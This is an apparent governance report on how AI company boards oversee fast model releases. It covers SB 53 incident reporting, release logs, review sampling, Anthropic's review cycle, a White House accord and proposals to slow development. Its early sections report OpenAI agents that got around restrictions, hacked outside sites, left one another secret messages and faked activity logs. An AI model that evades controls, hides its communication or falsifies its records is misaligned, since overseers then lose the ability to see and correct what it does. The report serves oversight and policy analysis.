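Finally, a company can meet every legal deadline and its directors may still learn of an incident from the press, because the victim or a reporter may disclose it first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. In September, as Mission Local recounts, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. It isn't publicly known when OpenAI's directors heard about either incident. Staff should message directors as soon as they confirm an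 alarm, even if nobody yet knows which laws apply.

### Reports and enforcement so far

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, and the state decided that the law didn't apply. Two OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 10 hearing. At that hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

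Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the deception category. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception arguably didn't apply. But it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and even less clear that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Assembly's paper left the deception category out of its summary of the law.

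The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. The question of catastrophic risk was still open, but a company that learns of faked logs should classify the incident again, because a new discovery could start the 15-day deadline.

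OpenAI had also noticed irregular activity in May. If California had required a report within 15 days, the state would have received it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that OpenAI understood what it was seeing. METR and Redwood can't say whether it did, because they had agreed not to examine how well the company investigated.

The EU code fits the incident better, because it covers serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI had signed it, and would have had five days to report the incident after learning its models were involved. It isn't publicly known whether the company did so, and the European AI Office couldn't enforce the rules until August 2.

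Little is known about other filings. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins after OpenAI did, and these didn't trigger California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized report on incidents by January 1, 2027. A low total could mean that companies had few incidents, that the law's definition excluded most incidents, or that companies didn't report them.

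There is no publicly documented fine under SB 53. Bonta, the state's attorney general, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in a different way, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, treats these gaps as something California can fix while it implements the law. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the state checks their claims. According to the study, California must therefore make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort it. Several contributors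 have since moved to organizations with a stake in those decisions, including one now at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

The definition of a critical safety incident may soon broaden. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as one, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. A board that wants its reporting rules to last should therefore have staff treat an escape like the one in July as reportable now.

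On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The recommendations would need new legislation. If they pass, a shutdown order could arrive before the board has a quorum, so directors should authorize in advance the manager on duty to obey it.

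## Reviewing releases already made

By the time a quarterly board meets, management and the safety committee have already decided almost every release since the last meeting. Directors can check whether the people who made those decisions stayed within their delegated authority, and then decide whether to change that authority before the next 13 weekly updates.

If an executive breaks a limit without causing harm, the board should still narrow or suspend the executive's authority. If the executive keeps to every limit but the model hurts people, the limits were wrong, and the board should tighten them or add a test.

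Directors who know how a release turned out tend to judge the decision by its result. They need a record of what the approvers knew at the time, including test results and objections, so they can tell whether a bad result came from a poor decision or from bad luck.

### What directors should receive

The report to directors starts with a log of every release and material change, including internal deployments. A change can be counted as material if it alters the tested combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings, or who can use it. Each entry gives the time, the change, the people who approved it, the test results and any objection.

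The release system should write these entries automatically. A log compiled from approval forms would have missed both of xAI's Grok incidents in 2025, because neither change to Grok's instructions went through approval. Software can also take the digital fingerprint of the live product every hour and compare it with the log. If the fingerprint matches no entry, somebody changed the product without approval.

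Few directors will read hundreds of entries, so staff should summarize them in two pages and keep the full log available. The example below continues the case of the chatbot with a 2.0% misuse success rate, whose board set a cumulative cap of one percentage point.

| Part of the report | Example for one quarter |
|---|---|
| Releases and material changes | 13 weekly updates, 64 changes to prompts, filters or settings, and two extensions of access |
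| Overrides | One: the chief executive and the head of safety, both named, released update 6 against a tester's written advice, for reasons attached |
| Breaches | One: update 4 exceeded the cumulative cap, and staff held it until they had reduced its misuse rate |
| Near-breaches | Two: updates 3 and 11 reached the early-warning level |
| Incidents | Five, two of which the company reported to a government |
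| Movement since the last reviewed version | Misuse success rate up from 2.0% to 2.6%, after a peak of 2.8% |
| Changes missing from the log | One prompt edit, which staff found and reversed after three hours |
| Corrections | One incident from last quarter that staff discovered in this one |
| Releases examined in depth | Five updates, two of them chosen at random |

If each override is recorded with the name of the executive who made it, directors can see whether one executive is responsible for most of them. Directors can also use the recorded reasons to check later whether the executive's predictions came true.

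Results just under the limit can reveal a problem even if every release passed. Suppose each update may raise the score by at most 0.5 points, and five updates raised it by 0.4 to 0.5 while none went slightly over. Staff may be adjusting each update until it just passes, or repeating the test and reporting the best result. Directors should ask how many times staff ran the test on each update.

Test scores don't reflect every change in what models can do. OpenAI's autumn 2026 changes to its agents, such as web browsing and self-scheduled tasks, were each modest, but together they let an agent do far more without a person watching. The report should therefore include a few sentences on what the company's models can do now that they couldn't do at the last review.

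### Choosing releases to examine

Software can check every log entry for procedure, such as whether the right people approved a change and whether its tests were complete. Checking whether the approval was sensible is harder, because somebody has to rerun tests on the stored version, read the objections, talk to the testers and compare what they expected with what happened. Staff might have time to do this for three of the 13 updates in a quarter.

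If one of the 13 updates is bad and staff choose three at random to review, they have a 3/13, or 23%, chance of including it. Raising that chance to 90% would take 12 reviews. Random selection is better at catching repeated mistakes than a single one. If three of the 13 updates are bad, the chance of picking at least one with three reviews rises to 58%. If there is one bad update every quarter, staff have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in a year.

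Staff can do better than random choice by examining the riskiest updates first. Suppose they mark three of the 13 as high-risk because those updates used a new kind of training, reached more people or came close to a limit. Suppose a bad update has a 70% chance of being among those three. The table compares this approach with random choice and shows what happens if the marking is useless or if an executive has passed off the bad update as routine.

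| Updates examined | Marking is useful | Marking is no better than chance | Bad update passed off as routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| The three high-risk updates | 70% | 23% | 0% |
| The three high-risk updates and two routine ones at random | 76% | 38% | 20% |

Choosing releases to review by their marked risk does no harm if the markings are uninformative. But it fails completely if someone can avoid review by calling an update routine, so part of the sample should be random. Two extra reviews chosen at random each quarter give a disguised update a 20% chance of being discovered. An executive who disguised one update every quarter would have a 59% chance of being caught within a year.

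These figures assume that reviewers always recognize the fault when they examine a bad update. If they recognize it only half the time, every chance in the table halves. The safety committee's staff should choose the random updates after the quarter ends, so that nobody knows in advance which files to tidy.

AI may eventually make sampling less important. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or the models. A model could read all 13 files in an afternoon. But Anthropic warns in the same policy that capable models might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, so people should still examine some releases the AI reviewer has passed.

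### Anthropic's review cycle

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the closest published example of such a review. It combines several reports on different schedules:

| Review | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every three to six months, and not with each new model | Overall risk from public models and the riskier internal ones |
| Off-cycle analysis | When Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk | That model |
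| Look-back | In the next Risk Report | Internal deployments decided between reports, changes to safeguards and missed safety goals |
| Noncompliance update | Quarterly, to the board | Staff reports that the company may have broken the policy, confirmed or not |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | Whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments |

The look-back is the part most like a board's review of delegated decisions. Anthropic has to explain how it decided to deploy a model internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned since. If Anthropic began using a model just after the cutoff date for one Risk Report, this explanation might not appear for about seven months, although the off-cycle rule should produce an analysis of the model's risks sooner.

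Anthropic had little to look back on in its first Risk Report, from February 2026. The table of contents shows the section on past decisions and the appendices both starting on page 91, so the section is at most a page long.

The second report, published on August 14, contained more serious findings. Over eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A board that meets quarterly would have held at least three scheduled meetings in that time. If software had regularly checked which filters covered which accounts, directors could have heard about the gap at the first one.

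A log also can't include incidents nobody has noticed. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, the earliest incident Anthropic found in its old test records dated from April 2026 and had gone undetected for about three months. A June report to directors would have looked accurate but omitted the incident, so each quarter's report needs a line for corrections to earlier ones.

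The August report also revealed a weakness in Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A board that learns this should shorten the delegation or require another kind of evidence, since limits based on those tests no longer restrict much.

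A director would struggle to find such points without help. The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At two minutes a page, a director would need more than six hours to read it for a single agenda item.

Williams and Freund say the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers can help, but they are also slow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of the February report and concluded that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR assessed the report both as it stood on April 27 and with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Neither the report nor METR's review covered the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an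 outside review of a whole Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August one.

The annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. This scope is narrow, but procedural faults can hide real risks. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Those tests could have made a model look safer than it was, though Anthropic judged the risk minimal. An outside reviewer could also settle disputes like the one in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post alleging that the company skipped an off-cycle analysis its policy required.

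Anthropic's board receives a lot of information about risk and possible violations. But the policy doesn't require a log of individual releases or a list of near-breaches, so directors who want to know how often executives came close to a limit would have to ask.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on controls and audits for frontier models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which gives each company four layers of control:

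- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the work and receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

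The last layer matters most for a part-time board because it gives auditors a way to reach directors, who would otherwise hear only management's account.

Developers face no penalties for breaking the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded that reducing the risks requires legal liability and regulation. The accord allows for the possibility that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

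An audit can give directors a warning they might not otherwise have received. If they consciously ignore it, they may breach their duty of oversight under Delaware law and could face consequences.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. By then SpaceX, which owns xAI, was representing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

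| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The board meeting is the least firm of these, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. January 31 is also 124 days after the signing, longer than a quarterly board cycle. At its autumn pace, OpenAI would make about 19 model releases in that time.

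Committees may have little to review at their first meetings. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and one hired on December 31 would have a month at most to examine the company before the committee met. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so directors could be reviewing compliance with rules the company adopted that week. A committee could still use the January meeting to decide which releases the auditor will examine, what records it can open and when it must report. The committee should also schedule the next meeting, since the December announcement set a date for only one.

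### Harm that review cannot undo

A review can only stop harm from continuing or happening again. If a board had found Anthropic's filter gap at its first quarterly meeting, the company could have closed it about eight months sooner. But if a contractor had obtained dangerous instructions in the first week, the board could not have taken them back.

How much this weakens the case for reviewing a release afterwards depends on the kind of change:

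| Change | Is later review enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing open weights | No | The company can't recall copies |
| First use of a model with a new and severe capability, inside or outside the company | No | One attack could do lasting damage before directors meet |
| Turning off a safeguard against catastrophic misuse | No | A single user may be enough to cause the harm |
| Giving more people access to an ordinary model | Usually | The company can restrict access again, but more people may be harmed first |
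| Ordinary update or prompt change | Usually | Staff can reverse it within minutes or a day if they are monitoring it |
| Gradual movement across many updates | Yes, with a cumulative cap | Directors can see the pattern and reverse it before it goes far |

Even an ordinary update can permanently harm some people, as the sycophantic GPT-4o may have done. But holding every update for a board vote would be a poor remedy, because the best evidence often comes after release. By their next scheduled meeting, OpenAI's directors could have had the complaints about GPT-4o, the usage records and an explanation of what the tests had missed.

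A board can also learn from later review that it has put a change in the wrong row. If directors discover that management has been switching off bioweapon filters as a routine account setting, they should require a vote before anyone does it again and have staff search the old log for every other time it happened.

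## Whether releases should slow to match the board

Reviewing a release afterward can't undo the worst harm, so directors have to decide on some releases in advance. A board can adapt to a fast developer by delegating decisions and meeting more often. The developer could instead release less often. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now both argue for some kind of slowdown.

### The argument for slowing down

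The case for matching releases to the board runs as follows:

1. Somebody independent of management should approve consequential releases.
2. Directors need time to understand a release before they approve it.
3. They need more time than developers now leave between releases.
4. Developers should therefore leave more time between releases.

The first premise has wide support, but its supporters disagree about who should approve releases. Williams and Freund at GovAI want a board vote on models above a set capability level. Sharma wants companies to specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, with the reasons recorded before the model is released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei assigns the checking to outside evaluators with the same access as employees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself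 at all. The premise is convincing for models that could do severe and lasting harm, but much weaker for an update that fixes how a model reads images.

Few people would dispute the second premise. Anthropic's August risk report takes more than six hours to read, and a director also has to question the testers and attend the meeting, so ten hours of a director's time for each serious release is a reasonable guess.

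Whether the third premise holds depends on which releases go to directors and how often they meet. In autumn 2026, OpenAI made about five release decisions that a safety committee would probably have wanted to vote on: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra (which it held back), the biology and cybersecurity models, and GPT-6.2 Astra. They came over 75 days, an average of 19 days apart. A director with five hours a week for this work could handle one decision every two weeks, so a committee could keep up on average, though it would struggle when two came six days apart, as the biology and cybersecurity models did. A board that meets quarterly would fall behind, because each decision would wait an average of 53 days for a vote.

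Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that releases should slow to match the board. Directors need time between the end of testing and the launch, which doesn't require more time between launches. If a committee spends ten days on every serious release, each of those launches comes ten days later, but the number of launches a year stays the same because directors can start on one model before they finish another. Releases have to become less frequent only if directors run out of hours, and the board can first try sending them fewer routine decisions.

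### Whether testing has become too short

Safety testing may need more time than board review does. OpenAI gave its testers a few days in April 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. The same month, METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

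In 2026 OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first public warning about Astra's cyber capabilities to a confirmed rating. If the company had insisted on launching within a week, it would have had to choose its safeguards before it knew how dangerous the model was.

These cases suggest that a few days is too short to test a model that may have reached a new capability level. They don't show how long is enough, because none compares short and long tests of the same model. Extra time also does little if the tests are poor. By August 2026 Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering gains in ability, and running them for another month would not have changed that. METR had access to confidential evidence when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, yet *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of that evidence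 as open to several interpretations.

A board can set a minimum testing period, perhaps four weeks for any model that might cross a capability threshold. This protects testers from the pressure of a launch date without limiting how many models the company releases in a year.

### Objections to slower releases

If every release had to wait for the board, fixes would have to wait too. A company that finds a new way to trick its chatbot into helping hackers has to close the gap within hours. Exempting fixes solves most of this problem, as long as the exemption covers only changes that restrict a model or lower its measured risk. A new model like Astra, which was safer than its predecessor in some ways and riskier in others, is a harder case. Such a model shouldn't count as a fix, but directors should remember that customers will keep using the older one until the new one is released.

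Frequent small releases may also be safer than rare large ones. If a developer saves up 13 weekly changes, ships them together once a quarter, and users then report a problem, engineers have 13 possible causes to check, plus 78 pairs of changes that might have caused it in combination. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes in this way. With weekly updates, staff can usually identify the faulty change and reverse it. This is a good reason not to slow ordinary updates, especially if a cumulative cap stops them from adding up to something directors would have refused. It doesn't apply to open weights or to a model that could do lasting damage in a day, because the developer can't learn safely from a mistake it can't reverse.

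Executives most often object that a company slowing down alone will lose ground to less careful rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a refusal to slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The company's exception for risks that rivals also pose rests on similar reasoning.

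Yet both companies have accepted delays on their own. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November. Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes further, arguing that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes its rivals to race. If so, a leader that slows down may reduce some of the pressure on its rivals. The objection is stronger against long delays. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for only 69 days, so if the company had held it back for 90 days, its successor might have been ready before Fable 5.1 was released.

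Finally, a board can speed up its own decisions. A committee that meets every two weeks and has its own technical staff can vote on nearly all serious releases without delaying any of them by more than 16 days. This disrupts the company less than slowing all its work to a quarterly schedule, so a board should try it first. But faster votes can't make up for unfinished tests. If the committee approves a model on three days of evidence, the weakness in oversight has only moved from the meeting schedule to the testing.

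### Designs between weekly launches and quarterly votes

A board that wants some delay has several ways to get it without holding every release for a scheduled meeting.

| Design | Added delay | What directors know when they vote | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly release window, with fixes exempt | 15 days on average, 30 at most | The finished test results | Teams may rush work to catch the window |
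| Approval at the start of training | None at launch | The cost, size and security plan, but not what the model will be able to do | Directors may hesitate to stop a model after paying for it |
| Staged access, with a vote before general release | About two weeks for most customers | The test results and how the first customers used the model | The first customers can still misuse it |
| At least 60 days between large jumps in capability | Up to 60 days | How the previous model behaved in use | Somebody has to define a large jump |

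Release windows work best if the committee meets a few days before each one, so that no launch falls just before a meeting. But a team that misses a monthly window is delayed by 30 days, compared with seven for a weekly release, so its manager has more reason to call an unfinished test good enough. The board can reduce this pressure by requiring complete results a week before the window and letting the committee open an extra window.

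Approval at the start of training fits a quarterly board best, because large runs take months to plan. But directors would have to vote again later, since they can't sensibly approve a release before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

Staged access is probably the best choice for most new models that stay on the developer's own servers. In June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations, 12 days before it got clearance for a broad launch. A committee that met every two weeks and needed papers two days ahead would have had a 71% chance of voting in that time. With a first stage of 16 days, the committee could always vote before the stage ended. Part of that stage could overlap with the 30 days of early access that developers may give the US government. If a model might be severely dangerous, the committee still has to approve the first stage before it begins, because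 a serious accident could happen even with only 20 customers.

A minimum interval between large jumps would give people outside the company time to adapt. Security teams, for example, could patch flaws that a new model can exploit. But executives could avoid the interval by splitting one big jump into three smaller ones. Measuring each model against the last one that directors reviewed prevents this because it counts the smaller jumps together, as the cumulative cap does for updates. Choosing how to measure the jumps is a harder problem.

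### What a 90-day delay would cost

Directors may have the authority to delay a model but find that the company can't afford it. Sharma's proposal would warn them in time by having the chief financial officer work out, before each launch, how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, bills, forecasts to investors and promises to customers. He chose 90 days as a stress test and doesn't suggest that every model should wait that long.

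Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a quarter and expects a new model to bring in another $1.5 billion in its first 90 days. A simple budget might look like this:

| Effect of a 90-day delay | Change in cash |
|---|---|
| Sales the new model would have made | −$1,500 million |
| Existing customers who leave for a rival (2% of revenue) | −$240 million |
| Refunds and penalties for late delivery | −$60 million |
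| Extra testing and security work | −$50 million |
| Reserved computers that the company rents out | +$250 million |
| Total | −$1,600 million |

The budget leaves out the bill for the reserved computers because the company pays it whether or not it launches. The financial effect of a delay depends on how much of that computing the company can use or rent out while it waits.

A 90-day delay would cost a developer with $20 billion in the bank 8% of that money. A developer with $1 billion would run out before the 90 days were over unless it could borrow, so its directors couldn't credibly threaten a delay that long. Before the launch date is public, directors should find out whether their company could afford such a delay. They could then raise more cash, promise customers a range of dates, or remove launch dates from executives' bonuses.

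A two-week hold would cost around $250 million on this budget, at about $18 million a day. The real cost would probably be lower, since many customers who won't wait three months for a better model will wait two weeks.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 45% from the previous quarter, and $131 billion on hand in late October. If it expected to grow by 45% again and a 90-day delay eliminated all of that growth, its revenue in the next quarter would be $7.6 billion less than planned, a shortfall equal to about 6% of its cash. The company could survive that. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, nearly 48 times its third-quarter revenue, so it needs fast growth for years. Directors may worry less about paying for the delay than about how investors would interpret it.

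Directors also have to weigh the cost of a delay against the harm it might prevent. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Spending $1.6 billion on a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at least 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. The budget still helps directors who are otherwise told only that a delay would be "too expensive".

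Sharma adds that a delay has little effect if executives can ignore it. When someone bypasses a pause, the company should promptly tell the responsible committee and correct what went wrong. The board should decide the consequences in advance, because otherwise an executive could release the model anyway and keep the revenue after apologizing at the next meeting.

### Slower releases and slower capability growth

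A board can slow releases without slowing the company's development of more capable models. If it holds a finished model for 90 days, researchers can keep training the next one and use the held model to help, which widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about. A company can also pause training without stopping releases. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and again in September, yet its changelog lists fourteen model releases in the quarter that included both pauses.

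Delaying a launch could even speed up training, because serving a popular model takes a lot of computing power. After Astra came out, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A developer that holds back such a model has spare computing power, and the most obvious use for it is training. Directors who delay a release should therefore also decide how to use the computing power this frees.

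The kind of slowdown a board wants depends on the danger. Slower releases help against misuse by customers and faults that only show up in public use. They do little about Amodei's main worry, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself inside the company. To address that, directors have to limit training and internal deployment. Anthropic's six-week delay postponed the release and also limited employees' use of the model. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was slowing both development and releases.

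Directors can't tell from a count of releases whether capability growth has slowed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. A board that meets quarterly could follow all three, because they describe a trend and don't require a decision within days.

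### Slowing down together

If each company fears losing ground, they could all slow down at the same time. Amodei proposed this on September 12, 2026, asking developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Within days, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), an International Business Times article, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint safety body. The body could set checkpoints for models to pass as they became more powerful, so that no company had to slow down alone.

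In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measurement for such limits, as *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a short piece of text. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average this over the whole text. The average is the loss, L, and perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

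On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which is why they want rules that bind rivals too. In their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and shared limits would reduce some of that competition.

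Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

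OpenAI's history supports the first of these criticisms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 could do far more. A board that relied on perplexity to detect large jumps would have seen almost none. Since then the scores have improved quickly. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A board could still use perplexity as one warning among several, and compare each model with the company's earlier ones.

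All of these limits apply to capability, so a model below the limit could go on sale the day it was ready. Even a successful agreement would therefore leave directors with the same stream of releases to oversee. They would also have to decide whether the company has done enough to pass the next limit. That decision should come up rarely and with months of warning, which suits a board that meets quarterly.

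Agreeing to slow down may also be illegal. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on September 12, the day he made it. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among competitors that makes subscriptions worth less, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

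Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, and Amodei had written that coordination would need the government's help. But the suit gives directors a reason to be careful about how they justify a delay. Pachocki suggested that each company adopt the common limits individually, but a plaintiff could still call it an agreement if a board adopts a limit only because its rivals have promised to do the same. A board is much safer if it delays a model because of its own test results and records those results in its minutes before it knows what competitors will do.
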